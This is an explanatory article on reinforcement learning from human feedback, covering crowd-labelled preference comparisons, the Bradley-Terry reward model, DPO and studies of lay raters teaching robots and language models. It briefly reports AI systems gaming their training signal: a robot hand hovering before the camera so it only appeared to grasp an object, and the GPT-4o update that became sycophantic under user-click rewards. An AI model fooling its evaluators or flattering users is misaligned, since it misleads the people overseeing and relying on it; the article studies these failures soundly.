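# Learning reward functions from non-expert human feedback: what crowd-labelled preferences capture and what they lose

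## Why people teach machines by judging their behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gives a machine a goal without anyone having to write the goal down. People compare two examples of the machine's behaviour, such as two short clips of a simulated robot or two answers to the same question, and pick the better one. A program learns from their choices to give behaviour a numerical score, and further training pushes the machine towards behaviour with a high score. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and it later became a standard step in building chatbots. The people who choose are often not specialists. They include contractors, crowdworkers who do small paid tasks online, and users who press a thumbs-up button under an answer.

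The method builds on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system, or agent, receives an observation at each step and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that leads from observations to actions. A reward function attaches a number to what happens at each step, and training adjusts the policy to make the total as large as possible. In symbols, the quantity to maximise is

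J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is an average over chance events. The purpose of the whole exercise enters only through the rewards. If they are wrong, better training makes the agent better at the wrong thing.

In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but household tasks have no built-in score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and pointed out that the reward would have to be computable from the robot's sensors. Suppose a programmer awards one point for every object that leaves the table. A robot could then earn every point by sweeping the plates onto the floor. To penalise breakages, the programmer would need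 a way to detect them, and the robot would still be rewarded for removing a half-finished glass of wine, a guest's phone or a vase that belongs on the table. Each fix covers only a case the programmer thought of. Yet almost anyone who watched two attempts could tell which was better.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a small trial that compared a hand-written reward with one learned from human judgements. The task was to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. Staff spent two hours writing a reward formula, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a weighted mix of height and other quantities. The robot trained with this formula flipped, but less elegantly than one whose reward came from about 900 human comparisons, which took under an hour to collect.

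Besides programming, the alternatives to judging a machine's behaviour include demonstration and verbal advice. In imitation learning, the agent copies a person's recorded actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function that would explain a demonstration. Both need someone who can do the task, often by controlling the machine itself, and Christiano and colleagues noted that this is hard when the robot has many joints and a shape unlike a human's. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave the example of piloting a simulated helicopter, where a person must become skilled before their demonstrations are worth copying. They also considered verbal advice, which in 2009 usually had to be encoded as rules in a scripting language. Language models have since largely removed that obstacle, but it is still true, as Knox and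 Stone pointed out, that a trainer may know a performance was bad without knowing why.

Judging a behaviour takes less skill than performing it. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) make this point in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* with the proverb "everyone's a critic." In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare the human judge to a sports coach, who improves an athlete without being able to perform at the athlete's level. On this view, the trainer's own ability doesn't limit the machine's, and the survey cites game-playing agents that became better than the people who had trained them by feedback.

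OpenAI conceded in its post that the algorithm does only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. Most people can recognise a good backflip, but recognising a sound legal argument or a correct proof may take nearly as much knowledge as producing one, so the case for lay judgement is much weaker there.

### From button presses to comparisons

Knox and Stone's TAMER is an early example with real lay trainers. A person watched an agent on a screen and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learned to predict the trainer's signal for any action in any situation, and the agent took the action with the highest predicted signal. Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer had already taken long-term consequences into account, so the agent did not add up future rewards.

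Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. Some of them could not program, and none received any explanation of the learning algorithm. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines a game on average. The best automatic methods of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but they needed thousands of games to do so. Human feedback therefore made early learning faster but led to lower final scores. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could get the agent to play any better. On the car task, the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as or slightly better than the fifteen who had one. A group of four is too small to settle much, but the result fits the claim that judging behaviour needs no technical training.

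Knox and Stone suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same button press would mean something different at the end of a session than at the start. In a separate line of work, researchers asked people which of two behaviours was better, a judgement that doesn't require a fixed scale.

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarm robotics, where many small robots must produce a joint result. The researchers observed that a person can hardly act out the part of one robot in a swarm, and usually does not know what that robot should do. They likened the problem to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony gets its work done. In their method, the robot demonstrates a policy, a human ranks it against earlier ones, and a program updates its estimate of what the human values. The robot uses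 that estimate to find a new policy to demonstrate, and the process repeats. The human needs to know only which behaviour comes closer to the goal.

Ranking takes human time, so researchers next tried to ask fewer questions. *APRIL* (2012), by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, added a rule for choosing the most useful demonstration to show next. The person judged only whether each new demonstration was better than the best so far. On two test problems, a car in a valley and a simplified model of cancer drug dosing, the method caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rounds, even though the latter had started from an expert demonstration. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli replaced whole runs with pairs of short clips that began from the same state, reasoning that people find short clips easier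 to assess.

Both of these 2012 experiments used simulated judges instead of people. In the drug-dosing test, the "expert" was a rule that favoured whichever run ended with the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity. Wilson and colleagues used a program that had access to the target policy and answered with some random error. Both studies showed that a few well-chosen comparisons could be enough if the answers came from roughly the kind of source the method assumed, but they could not show that people are such a source.

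Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI laboratory DeepMind, adopted the clips and comparisons. They wanted a method that would work where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, let non-experts teach, scale to large problems, and take little of the users' time. The last two aims conflict, because an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice and no one can watch all of it. The researchers therefore fitted a neural network, called a reward model, to the human choices and used it to score everything the agent did. For the backflip, people judged clips for less than an hour, and the agent had about 70 hours of simulated practice.

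Contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of each task supplied most of the human comparisons on standard benchmarks, and their choices were enough to teach most of those tasks. The best-known demonstration, a backflip, is weaker evidence that non-experts can teach machines, because the researchers judged the clips themselves.

Later work applied the same structure to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. A team of 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to tune the language model to score highly on the reward model. Here the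 policy is the language model and the behaviour is text. The method still used demonstrations, with about 13,000 prompts going into the imitation step and 33,000 into the reward model.

### Who counts as a non-expert

Akrour and colleagues wrote about an "expert" and Christiano and colleagues about "non-expert" users, but the two words could describe the same person. The expert in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* cannot solve the task and only has to tell a better attempt from a worse one. The terms are confusing because "non-expert" can mean someone who lacks knowledge of machine learning, knowledge of the subject being judged, or a stake in the outcome.

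| Rater | Knows machine learning? | Knows the subject? | Has a stake in the outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor | Usually not | Varies from item to item | Little; the output is for someone else |
| Crowdworker | Usually not | Often unknown to the developer | Little beyond the payment |
| User giving a thumbs-up | Usually not | Varies; may have asked for want of knowledge | Yes; the answer is for them |

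Raters' ignorance of machine learning seems to do little harm, and the method was meant to let people without that knowledge teach. Ignorance of the subject is more serious, though how serious depends on the task. The 2017 contractors were unfamiliar with the simulated environments, but anyone can see whether a stick figure has fallen over. OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors with a screening test, which gives some assurance of care and skill. But no team of 40 will know every subject that customers ask about, so a contractor may be well informed on one prompt and a layperson on the next. The term "lay rater" is best kept for someone who judges without professional knowledge of the subject.

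Having a stake in the answer can both help and harm a user's judgement. Users know why they asked the question, while a contractor has to guess. But users also enjoy being agreed with, and praise for a poem is more likely to please the user who wrote it than a contractor.

### What a reward could be faithful to

A reward model that fits its feedback data perfectly may still not match the judgement the rater would endorse on reflection, or what the developer or the public intended. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan, gets warm praise and clicks thumbs-up. A year later, having lost their savings, they wish it had criticised the plan. The developer may have wanted candid answers all along, and the public might want something else. These preferences often coincide with the click, but when they differ, the data record only the click.

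Economists and philosophers have long worried about such gaps. *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, draws on that literature to separate a choice (what do I want?) from a preference (is this better than that?). Some economists hold that people also have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes not to want a cigarette. Lambert adds that raters' preferences can shift as they label many examples, although the usual models treat each answer as independent of the last.

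In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. A later post said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, which quoted that post, the changes had weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check, and the company had passed over expert testers' reports about the model's behaviour. OpenAI withdrew the update, deciding that the behaviour users had approved with their clicks was not what it had meant to build. OpenAI diagnosed the problem itself and blamed several changes in combination, so the episode does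 not show how much harm the clicks did by themselves.

The choice of target also determines what researchers can measure. In the 2017 experiments each game had a hidden score, so Christiano and colleagues could compare the agent's result with the intended goal. A chatbot has no such score, so Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on ratings by their own contractors and checked these against ratings by contractors who had supplied no training data. They described the outcome as alignment to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly contractors and researchers, which is a suitably modest claim about the first target.

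Between the rater's screen and the trained system a judgement passes through six stages, and something can go missing at each.

- **Seeing.** The rater gets a clip or a text, seldom everything that happened. OpenAI's 2017 post already described a robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object and only appeared to grasp it.
- **Choosing.** The rater turns an impression into an answer, perhaps in a hurry.
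- **Recording.** The database of Christiano and colleagues stored which clip won, or that the two tied. It held nothing about how clear the win was, and it left out pairs that the rater could not compare.
- **Scoring.** A neural network condenses the recorded answers into one number for each behaviour.
- **Pooling.** Answers from many people go into the same fit, commonly as if one person had given them all.
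- **Optimising.** Training searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that no rater has ever looked at.

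## How a reward model is fitted to pairwise choices

Christiano and colleagues ran their method as a loop. People compared clips, a network learned scores from their answers, the agent trained on those scores, and the program drew new pairs of clips from the agent's changed behaviour. The designers have to make decisions at every step, and some of these decisions change the learned reward even when the raters' answers stay the same.

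### Showing a pair and recording the answer

The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. With very short clips, contractors spent most of their time working out what was going on. Longer clips gave more information per judgement but less per frame. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip at which judging time had begun to rise in proportion to length.

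Contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a segment, the up key for a tie and the down key for "can't tell". The database stored each pair of segments with two weights, μ(1) and μ(2), which add up to 1. If the rater preferred segment 1, the weights were 1 and 0. If the rater marked a tie, each weight was one half. The database omitted pairs marked "can't tell".

Ties and "can't tell" answers therefore affect the fit differently. A tie is evidence that the two segments deserve similar scores, while a "can't tell" pair is discarded and has no effect. In the pendulum task, the instructions told contractors to expect many ties between pendulums that had both fallen over, and many "can't tells" where a pendulum had swung off the screen. Recording a tie as half a preference for each segment also loses information, because ten raters who all find two segments equally good leave the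 same evidence about the scores as ten who hold firm opinions and split five against five.

Comparisons of chatbot answers follow the same pattern, with a prompt and two answers in place of the clips. Lambert describes two rating scales in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. One has five points with a tie in the middle, like the scale used by the public comparison site LMArena. The other has eight points and no tie, and the AI company Anthropic used it for early versions of its model Claude. Almost all developers reduce each rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting, which discards how strong the preference was. On a scale with no tie, a rater who sees no difference between the answers still has to pick one. These random picks cancel out over many comparisons, but a single one looks just like a real preference. The problem grows as models improve. Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward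 Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that evaluators need procedures for ties once the systems they compare become hard to tell apart.

### From answers to scores

To fit scores to these records, the program needs an assumption about how scores lead to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing one item over another depend only on the gap between their scores:

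P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1.39 gives 80% and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A later section discusses whether people choose in this way.

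For segments, the network gives a reward r to each step, and the score of a segment is the sum over its steps. If R(1) and R(2) are the two sums, then

P(1 beats 2) = exp R(1) / (exp R(1) + exp R(2))

which is the same as σ(R(1) − R(2)). Suppose the network gives the three steps of one clip rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the three steps of another 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. The sums are 1.4 and 0, so the model predicts that raters will choose the first clip about 80% of the time. Raters judge only whole clips, but because the score is a sum, the network ends up with a reward for every single step, which is what the agent needs for its training. The plain sum also treats raters as indifferent to when in the clip the good or bad things happen.

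Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the recorded answers:

loss = − Σ [ μ(1) ln P(1 beats 2) + μ(2) ln P(2 beats 1) ]

The loss is a sum over all pairs in the database. If the network predicted an 80% chance that the rater would prefer the first clip and the rater did, the pair adds −ln 0.8 = 0.22 to the loss. If the rater preferred the second clip, the pair adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61, so answers with a low predicted probability change the scores more. For a tie, the loss is smallest when both predictions are 50%.

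With a language model, the network usually scores a whole answer at once. For a prompt x with answers y₁ and y₂,

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

and if y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, the loss for the pair is

loss = − ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

According to Lambert's *Lecture 2*, developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model. The layer outputs one number at the end of the answer, and developers typically make only one pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting. When a rater ranks several answers to one prompt, the ranking yields many pairs; four answers, for instance, give six. Because these pairs all come from one person's ranking of answers to one prompt, OpenAI put all the pairs from a prompt into the same training batch for InstructGPT and divided their loss by the number of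 pairs.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change its predictions. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the rewards to an average of zero, and also rescaled them to a fixed spread. Harder problems, discussed later, arise when different goals fit the same comparisons.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call Bradley-Terry the predominant approach to learning from pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compared it with reward models based on ordinary classification in over 12,000 training runs, with six levels of label noise, and found that the classifiers also worked well. Gehrmann notes that reward models are now less central to training where a program can check the answer, as in many mathematics problems.

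### The same answers, two different rewards

Take three answers to one prompt, A, B and C. Raters prefer A to B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B to C in 8 of 10. Nobody has compared A with C. The Bradley-Terry model can match both results exactly by choosing gaps that give 80%:

gap = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39

The gap between A and C is then twice as large, at ln 16, or about 2.77. The model predicts that A will beat C in 16 out of 17 comparisons, or about 94%. In the fitted model, two moderate preferences thus imply a strong one between A and C, a pair that no rater has seen.

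Christiano and colleagues did not use the plain formula. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. Someone working through hundreds of pairs with the arrow keys will now and then press the wrong one. Half of the random answers land on A by luck, so the prediction becomes

P(A beats B) = 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05

To produce the same 8 wins in 10, σ(gap) must now be 0.75 / 0.9, or five sixths, which makes the gap ln 5 = 1.61. The gap between A and C is ln 25 = 3.22, so A's predicted share of wins over C is 0.9 × 25/26 + 0.05, or about 92%.

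The raters gave the same answers in both cases, but the learned rewards differ by 16% because the size of a learned reward depends on how often the designer assumes raters make mistakes. If the designer attributes some of B's wins to mistakes, A must be better than its win rate alone would imply. Comparing A directly with C could in principle show which assumption is right, but it would take around 400 answers to distinguish 94% from 92% with any confidence, even if the 8-in-10 rates were known exactly. With only ten answers per pair, chance is a larger source of error than either assumption. One more win for A would raise the plain gap to 2.20, and one fewer would lower it to 0.85.

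Rescaling the rewards removes the difference in this example, because both gaps grew by the same proportion. That doesn't hold in general.

| Share of comparisons won | Gap with no random answers | Gap with 10% random answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 95% | 2.94 | No finite value |

The assumption stretches large reward gaps more than small ones, so it changes the value of a big improvement relative to a small one. This matters when an agent has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

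The 10% figure was a design choice that seemed to help in early experiments. Christiano and colleagues later tested their system by removing components one at a time, but did not remove the error term. They also applied the same rate to every contractor, whereas some later methods estimate each rater's reliability separately.

### Why unanimous answers need a brake

If A wins all ten comparisons, the plain model has no finite best-fitting gap, because widening the gap always lowers the loss. The total loss is 1.27 at a gap of 2, 0.07 at a gap of 5 and 0.0005 at a gap of 10. The error term limits the loss from a single wrong answer, because the model's probability of a wrong answer is never below 5%, but the best-fitting gap is still infinite once A wins at least 95% of the comparisons.

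Unanimity is also weak evidence of a strong preference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair in which people prefer one answer 80% of the time. With few labels, that answer can easily win every comparison. With three labels, it does so about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and with only one label per pair, every pair is unanimous.

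Designers therefore regularise the fit by adding a penalty for extreme solutions. As a simplified example, suppose A has won ten out of ten comparisons and the program adds half the square of the gap to the loss. The best gap is then 1.63. With a penalty one tenth as strong, it is 3.36. The raters' answers put A ahead in both cases, by an amount that depends on the penalty the designer chose.

In a real reward model the penalty is less direct. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights, and adjusted the penalty so that the loss on held-out comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The network also scores all its clips with one set of weights, so it cannot widen the gap between two clips' scores without disturbing other gaps. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds to the objective a penalty that keeps the best-fitting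 probability away from 1, and so keeps the gap finite.

### Training the policy and choosing the next pairs

Once the scores exist, ordinary reinforcement learning takes over, with the predicted reward in place of a game score. For language models, developers usually add a penalty for straying from the model they started with. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

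where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

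The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward / β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The output is therefore sensitive to the size of the learned gaps. Suppose A and B were equally likely at the start. With β = 1 and a gap of ln 4, the best policy gives A four times as often as B, which matches the raters' split of 8 to 2. With β = 0.1, it gives A about a million times as often, because 4 to the power of 10 is roughly a million. Under the 10% error assumption, the ratio is nearly ten million. A moderate preference in the data can thus become a near-certainty in the output, although real training may stop well short of this optimum.

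As the policy changes, it produces behaviour unlike anything in the database, so Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons throughout training. In the robotics tasks, they took a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained agent and collected the rest at a falling rate. For the Atari video games, they trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new behaviour would carry enough weight. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the comparisons captured only part of the goal and the results were poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies.

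The researchers used an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same job, to choose which pairs to show raters. They fitted three reward predictors, each to a different random resample of the database, then rescaled and averaged their outputs to get the reward. For every pair sent to a rater, the program compared ten candidates and favoured those on which the three predictions differed most. A rater's choice should be informative when the predictors give a clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, but will probably add little when they all give it 80%.

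Choosing the pairs on which the predictors disagree most is sensible, but in some tasks the agents did worse than when the program picked pairs at random. These tests used a program that always answered according to the true game score or task reward, so confused raters cannot explain the result. Christiano and colleagues called their measure of uncertainty crude, and would have preferred to choose pairs by how much an answer was expected to improve the result. The three predictors may disagree most about unusual behaviour that has little bearing on how to do the task well.

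The choice of pairs can also affect what the reward model learns about pairs already in the data. Pukdee and colleagues proved that when choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fit is the closest approximation to them, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In the example of A, B and C, suppose raters prefer A to C only 80% of the time, instead of the 94% the model predicts from the other two pairs. No set of scores can match all three results. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit predicts 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 87% for A over C, which is wrong for every pair. If the data contains no comparisons of A and C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly, and its error on A and C can't be detected from the data.

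### Fitting the policy without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy and runs it backwards. If a reward function determines the best policy, then a policy also reveals the reward for which it would be best:

r(x, y) = β ln[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

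Here π is the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy. An answer has a high implied reward if training has made it more likely than it was. The last term would be expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between them, so it cancels. Putting the implied rewards into the earlier loss gives

loss = − ln σ( β ln[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β ln[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

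Developers can minimise this loss directly by adjusting the language model, usually on a fixed set of comparisons. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as a standard form of RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and single-turn dialogue, and was much simpler to run.

DPO still assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it has the same problem when raters are unanimous. If the data imply an infinite gap in score between two answers, the best policy gives the loser a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF has some protection against this, because a regularised reward model never reaches the infinite gap. DPO lacks that protection because it has no separate reward model to regularise, although developers can still stop training early.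 Their alternative, identity preference optimisation, replaces the unbounded score with the probability that people prefer an answer to a randomly drawn rival. Since that probability cannot exceed 1, the penalty for leaving the starting policy still restrains the policy when the raters all agree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that direct methods in general can still push a policy too far towards an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Developers also have no separate score to inspect, because the stand-in is now part of the policy.

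## What lay raters have taught successfully

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues remain one of the cleanest tests of lay teaching because every benchmark task had a hidden score. The researchers used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They blacked out the score on the games' screens so that the agent could learn the goal only from the comparisons. They also kept the simulations running when a robot fell over, because a sudden ending would have revealed that falling was bad.

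The experiments compared three ways of teaching agents. Some agents learned from people's choices between clips. Others learned from synthetic labels, made by a program that always picked the clip with the higher hidden score. The rest learned from the true reward through ordinary reinforcement learning. The difference in performance between agents trained on human and synthetic labels shows how much people's mistakes and habits hurt, or occasionally help. The difference between those trained on synthetic labels and the true reward shows how much performance is lost through the method itself.

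### Robots and video games

Contractors received a short description of each task and a general rule to pick the clip in which better things happen, judging only what the clip shows. For Ant, a four-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot stood upright and, if that didn't settle it, the one in which it moved faster to the right. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging its clips, since it is often hard to tell what a game is about from a short clip.

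With instructions like these, the contractors applied a goal that someone else had already stated. The experiments therefore test whether lay people can pass on a goal accurately, which is easier than finding out what they themselves want.

On the robot tasks, people made 700 comparisons per task, which takes less than an hour at the usual pace. With that many labels, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. The researchers had first removed a penalty for using too much force, which raters could not have seen. Human labels were at least half as efficient as synthetic labels generated by a program, and sometimes equally efficient.

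On Ant, human labels did significantly better than synthetic ones. The researchers attributed this to the instruction about standing upright, which gave the agent a useful intermediate goal in learning to walk. The task's built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus helped less. The result was therefore partly due to whoever wrote the instruction.

The Atari games needed more labels, with 5,500 comparisons each, or roughly five hours of work. At the US minimum wage, this cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing. On most games, human labels did as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often matched the results of 40% fewer perfect synthetic labels, or about 3,300. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this might be because contractors made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, and they worked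 at uneven rates, which bunched the labels around narrow stretches of the agent's behaviour.

Two games departed from this pattern. One was Enduro, a racing game in which the aim is to overtake other cars. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so it learns little from the game's score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they taught beat one that learned from the true score with the same kind of algorithm. An agent trained with a different algorithm, DQN, used only the score and did about as well as the human-taught agent. This suggests that the contractors' answers made up for a weakness in one kind of learning algorithm and weren't necessarily a better statement of the goal.

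In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours. The agent taught by people never got past the first level, whereas an agent trained on synthetic labels eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. The method could therefore learn the game from comparisons, and the problem was the human answers. The researchers thought that the Qbert clips, which lasted under two seconds, might be too confusing to evaluate.

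Each result from human feedback comes from a single run, while the other results average three or five runs. Reinforcement learning results vary a good deal between runs, so luck may have contributed to those on Ant, Enduro and Qbert. For lack of time, one of the researchers labelled two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, so the evidence about contractors comes from the other six robot tasks and seven games.

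### Who taught the backflip

According to the paper, the researchers judged the clips for all three behaviours they taught that had no score. Besides the backflip, these were moving forward on one leg, which a two-legged robot learned from 800 comparisons, and driving level with other cars in Enduro, which took about 1,300.

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) gave a different impression in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*. They wrote that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough, and gave the backflip as an example. The 30-minute figure is also doubtful, because the backflip's 900 comparisons would take 45 to 75 minutes at the contractors' usual pace.

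A researcher who knows how the program will use the answers may be better than a layperson at judging early attempts at a backflip. A layperson can surely recognise a backflip, but the first attempts look nothing like one, and the rater has to decide which of two clumsy falls is more promising. The contractors' instructions do include a line on driving level with other cars, so lay raters may have tried that task, but the published result did not come from their feedback. The 2017 work therefore shows that contractors could teach goals for which a score already existed, but it did not test them on goals without one.

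### Larger crowds and real robots

Seven years later, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) filled part of this gap with a much larger study, *Uni-RLHF*. They hired about 100 crowdworkers with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics and collected their comparisons for simulated robots, Atari games and driving. The agents learned from fixed recordings of behaviour instead of practising. A reward model fitted to the crowd's answers scored the recordings, and a standard algorithm then trained the best policy it could from them.

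The driving results are the most interesting because a good reward for driving is hard to write. The researchers wrote one that combined eight factors, and agents trained on it succeeded in 70% of runs on average across three traffic scenarios. The average was 71% for agents trained on the crowd's comparisons and 63% for those trained on synthetic labels. The crowd-trained agents also drove more cautiously and followed the rules more closely.

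On Qbert, agents trained on crowd labels scored about 11,300 on average, compared with 11,000 for those trained on the game's own score and 8,200 for those trained on synthetic labels. The recordings already contained a lot of competent play, which the reward model only had to identify, whereas the 2017 agent had to discover it. The result therefore doesn't mean that people had become better at judging Qbert clips. In Breakout, where the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, the agent trained on crowd labels scored 34, compared with 80 for the one trained on the game's own score.

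Yuan and colleagues also showed how much the rest of the system can affect how good the raters seem. On one walking task, they fitted two kinds of neural network to the same crowd labels and used the same algorithm to train the policy. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the agent scored 26 with one network and 84 with the other. The first result alone might have suggested that crowdworkers can't teach walking, but the second was slightly above the 81 achieved with the hand-written reward.

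Label quality depended on preparation. For one driving task, the researchers compared crowdworkers' answers with their own. Accuracy rose when the workers saw five worked examples with explanations, and rose again when the researchers discarded labels from people who failed checks against expert answers. Agreement eventually reached 98%. Discarding those labels raises agreement partly by definition, since it removes people who disagree, but the result also suggests that the task had right answers most people could learn to see.

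*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most preference research in robotics uses a program in place of human judges because of the cost. Studies that do use people are usually small. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people who were not among the authors each judged 50 pairs of videos for each of two tasks, button pressing and door opening. For *CRED* (2026), 25 people recruited on a university campus answered six questions per task, and the researchers then ran the resulting rewards on physical robots. The instructions again fixed the goal in advance. Participants learned, for example, that a robot could cross grass but might waste energy doing so. Both studies used the answers mainly to compare learning algorithms, so they add only a little to what is known about lay teachers.

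### Teaching language models to summarise

Text takes longer to judge than a clip of a falling robot, and people differ more about what makes it good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early attempt at OpenAI, ran into both problems. The researchers hired raters through the labelling company Scale AI and had them pick the best of four texts. The raters agreed with the researchers 38% of the time on the sentiment of a passage and 46% of the time on summaries, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The raters also liked summaries that copied sentences from the source. In a sense they taught the model this preference successfully, since it learned to copy, but the researchers didn't want it to.

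Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix this by working much more closely with the raters. They recruited people from the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and gave them paid training that showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The researchers also ran a shared chat room, held office hours, showed raters cases on which they had disagreed, and dismissed the weakest performers.

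The task was to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what each seemed to mean without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They made 64,832 comparisons in all.

On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs to 85% for the best raters on the easiest. Researchers also agreed on only 65% of the hardest pairs, but on about 95% after discussing them.

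The team asked raters to compare the model's summaries with the summaries that posters had written of their own posts. Raters preferred the model's summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. A larger model trained on feedback did better still, but it had also learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered its share by roughly five points, to about 65%, which left most of the improvement intact.

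The model also wrote good summaries of news articles without being trained on any. This is some evidence that the raters had taught it what makes a summary good in general, not just what suits Reddit posts.

### Teaching assistants

Raters for InstructGPT needed broader judgment than raters of summaries, because an assistant has to deal with almost any request. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates on how often they agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and on how well they wrote careful replies to sensitive requests. They also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive content. They set cut-offs of about 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the writing, but applied them with some discretion. Most of the raters they chose lived in the United States or Southeast Asia.

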